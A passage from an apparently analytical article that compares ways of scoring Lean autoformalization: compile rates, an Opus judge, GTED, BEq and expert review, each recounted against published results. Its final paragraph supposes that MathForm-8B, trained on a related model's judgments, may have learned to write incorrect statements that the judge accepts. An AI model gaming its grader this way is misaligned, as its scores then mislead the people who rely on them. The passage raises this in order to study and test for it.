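Lean and Opus give different results for 77 translations, or 41%. In most of these cases, the mathematics seems right but the Lean is invalid. For example, one exercise is to prove that quotients of a solvable group are solvable, and the model wrote `Solvable` instead of Mathlib's `IsSolvable`. A compile rate counts this as a failure, while a judge that overlooks syntax counts it as a success. In the 16 semantic-only failures, the compile rate counts a statement as a success although Opus considers it wrong.

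Dai and colleagues then tried three methods that use Lean's verdict:

- *Lean-Retry* returns Lean's error messages to the model, which has up to three chances to correct its translation.
- *Sample-Filter* draws four translations and keeps the first that compiles.
- *SAF* has the model fill in a form with fields for the objects, hypotheses and conclusion. A fixed program assembles these into Lean, and the model revises the form if Lean reports errors.

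Each method added 34 to 36 true successes. The researchers also scored all the translations with GTED, the tree metric described earlier, and counted a similarity of at least 0.5 as a match.

| | One attempt | Lean-Retry | Sample-Filter | SAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 59.7% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 75.3% |
| Opus accepts | 51.1% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| GTED accepts | 44.1% | 44.1% | 43.5% | 32.3% |
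| Gap (points) | 7.0 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 37.1 |

Whether compiler feedback appears to help depends on the metric. Opus scores show a large improvement where GTED scores show none, or even a decline.

Dai and colleagues attribute the growing gap to rewrites that the compiler forces. When Lean rejects a translation, the model may turn a hypothesis into a property of a type, move a quantifier, or switch to another Mathlib definition, such as `CompactSpace X` in place of `IsCompact Set.univ`. All of these changes can preserve the claim, but they alter the operator tree, and GTED counts the edits. In a topology exercise, the reference and the candidate write the same function type in two ways, `A → B` and `∀ _ : A, B`, and GTED gives the pair a similarity of 0.143. This difference should not lower the score, because in Lean `A → B` is only notation for `∀ _ : A, B`.

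### A recount of the gap

The contrast between 7 points and 26 to 37 points exaggerates this effect, because Opus's share includes only translations that compile, while GTED's also includes some that don't. GTED's share of 44.1% for single attempts corresponds to 82 translations, but its published precision and its number of misses (translations that Opus accepts and GTED rejects) imply that only 61 of these compile. The other 21 resemble the reference closely enough to pass, although Lean rejects them. The next table counts only compiling translations.

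| | Opus accepts | GTED accepts | Gap (points) | GTED misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95 | 61 | 18.3 | 38 of 95 (40%) |
| Lean-Retry | 131 | 71 | 32.3 | 62 of 131 (47%) |
| Sample-Filter | 131 | 73 | 31.2 | 62 of 131 (47%) |
| SAF | 129 | 56 | 39.2 | 76 of 129 (59%) |

On this count, GTED does register some improvement for Lean-Retry and Sample-Filter. Its miss rate rises by only seven points for these two methods, so much of the wider gap exists because they produce more good translations that GTED can miss. At the original miss rate of 40%, Lean-Retry would have had 52 misses instead of 62.

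Sample-Filter is also a problem for the idea of forced rewrites. The model never sees an error message under this method, so nothing forces it to rewrite a statement. Yet Dai and colleagues classify 35 of its 62 misses as structural changes, such as a moved quantifier, compared with 30 for Lean-Retry and 14 for single attempts. Selection alone can have this effect, because if a model knows two ways to write a statement and only the less familiar one compiles, a filter will keep that one.

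It is harder to say how often GTED's rejections are mistakes, because Opus supplied the labels and no Lean expert checked them. The structural changes include replacing an implication with an "if and only if" and omitting a hypothesis that Opus considered unnecessary. Such changes often alter a statement's meaning, so some of GTED's rejections may have been correct.

Opus's verdicts on semantic-only failures call for particular caution because 14 of the original 16 became true successes under Lean-Retry. Error messages can't have caused this, since a translation that compiles produces none. Either the model's first draft was different this time, or Opus judged a similar statement differently. In the other two cases, the reference was wrong, even though both come from the corrected benchmark. One reference adds the constant 1/(n + 2) n times instead of summing 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

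Opus's judgment of the overall direction is probably correct, though. People who read GPT-4o's translations found that filtering raised accuracy by 14 points, and BEq+ scores did not reflect most of that improvement either.

### BEq and GTED on olympiad problems

BEq and GTED use the same reference but can rank systems differently. In *IndiMathBench*, Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues (2025) applied both to models' translations of 312 problems from Indian mathematics olympiads. The models had excerpts from Mathlib and up to six rounds of compiler feedback. The table gives the number of problems. In the last column, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced a small InternLM2 model as the writer of BEq's equivalence proofs, and was given one attempt instead of 16.

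| | Compiles | GTED above 0.9 | BEq | BEq with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 243 | 138 | 54 | 67 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 222 | 119 | 52 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 215 | 103 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 151 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 235 | 124 | 38 | 36 |
| o3 | 205 | 119 | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 120 | 90 | 29 | 33 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 101 | 38 | 17 | – |

GPT-5 has more than twice as many close structural matches as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fewer translations that BEq can prove equivalent. Using a different prover preserves this result but reverses the order of o3 and GPT-4.1, so small differences in BEq scores mean little.

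GTED's ranking of the systems is much closer to the ranking by compile count than to BEq's. Of the 28 pairs of systems, GTED orders two differently from the compile counts and six differently from BEq. However, a translation can score high on GTED without being valid Lean. The older model o1-mini produced 79 translations with a similarity to the reference above 0.9, but only 44 that compiled, so at least 35 of the 79 were invalid. This is consistent with the 21 invalid translations that GTED apparently accepted from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

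BEq and GTED disagree about GPT-5 and Gemini, and either metric could be wrong. BEq's acceptances are reliable, but it rejected 197 compiling translations from GPT-5 and 104 from Gemini. If just one in ten of each model's rejected translations is faithful, GPT-5 ties with Gemini. GTED measures tree similarity, so a candidate with one wrong symbol can still score above 0.9.

The way the references were written adds to the doubt. Biyani and colleagues had two annotators write them with the help of the models' own translations, which GPT-5 had ranked and summarized. The annotators usually edited one of these translations rather than starting from scratch. The translation they started from will resemble the final reference in style as well as meaning, which favors the model that produced it, especially on GTED. An independent reading of GPT-5's and Gemini's translations would resolve the question,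 but the published comparison doesn't include one.

### Human and automated scores in MathForm

Pu and colleagues report human and automated scores for four translation models, including their own MathForm-8B, on two collections of abstract algebra problems, FATE-M and the harder FATE-H. For the automated score, a model succeeds on a problem if at least one of its eight translations compiles and the judge gpt-oss-120b accepts it. For the human score, the researchers picked one of the eight at random, and two experts decided whether it was faithful.

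| | FATE-M: judge, best of 8 | people, one of 8 | FATE-H: judge, best of 8 | people, one of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 17% | 12% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 85.3% | 68.0% | 48% | 27% |
| ReForm-32B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 52% | 41% |
| MathForm-8B | 97.3% | 76.7% | 63% | 42% |

The judge's scores and the experts' scores put the four models in the same order, which Pu and colleagues take as confirmation. But the two scores differ on the size of MathForm-8B's lead over ReForm-32B. On FATE-H, the lead is 11 points according to the judge and one point according to the experts. On FATE-M, it is 8.7 points according to the judge and 2.7 according to the experts.

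Most of MathForm-8B's lead in the human evaluation comes from writing valid Lean more often. Among the randomly chosen FATE-H translations, 54% of MathForm-8B's compile, compared with 50% of ReForm-32B's. Of those that compile, the experts judged 78% of MathForm-8B's and 82% of ReForm-32B's to be faithful.

The difference between best of eight and one of eight could explain the smaller lead even if the judge made no errors, because a model whose attempts vary more gains more from eight chances. But the judge also has eight chances to make a mistake. On the 200 pairs that experts relabeled, gpt-oss-120b judged 89.2% correctly, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 13% of the unfaithful pairs. It may do worse on FATE, since Patel and colleagues found that, with one prompt, it judged only 61% of graduate-level statements correctly.

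Such mistakes could favor MathForm-8B because its reward in training came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as the judge. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, training may have taught MathForm-8B to write incorrect statements that both accept. A direct test would have gpt-oss-120b grade the same randomly chosen translations as the experts, so that someone could inspect the Lean statement behind each disagreement.
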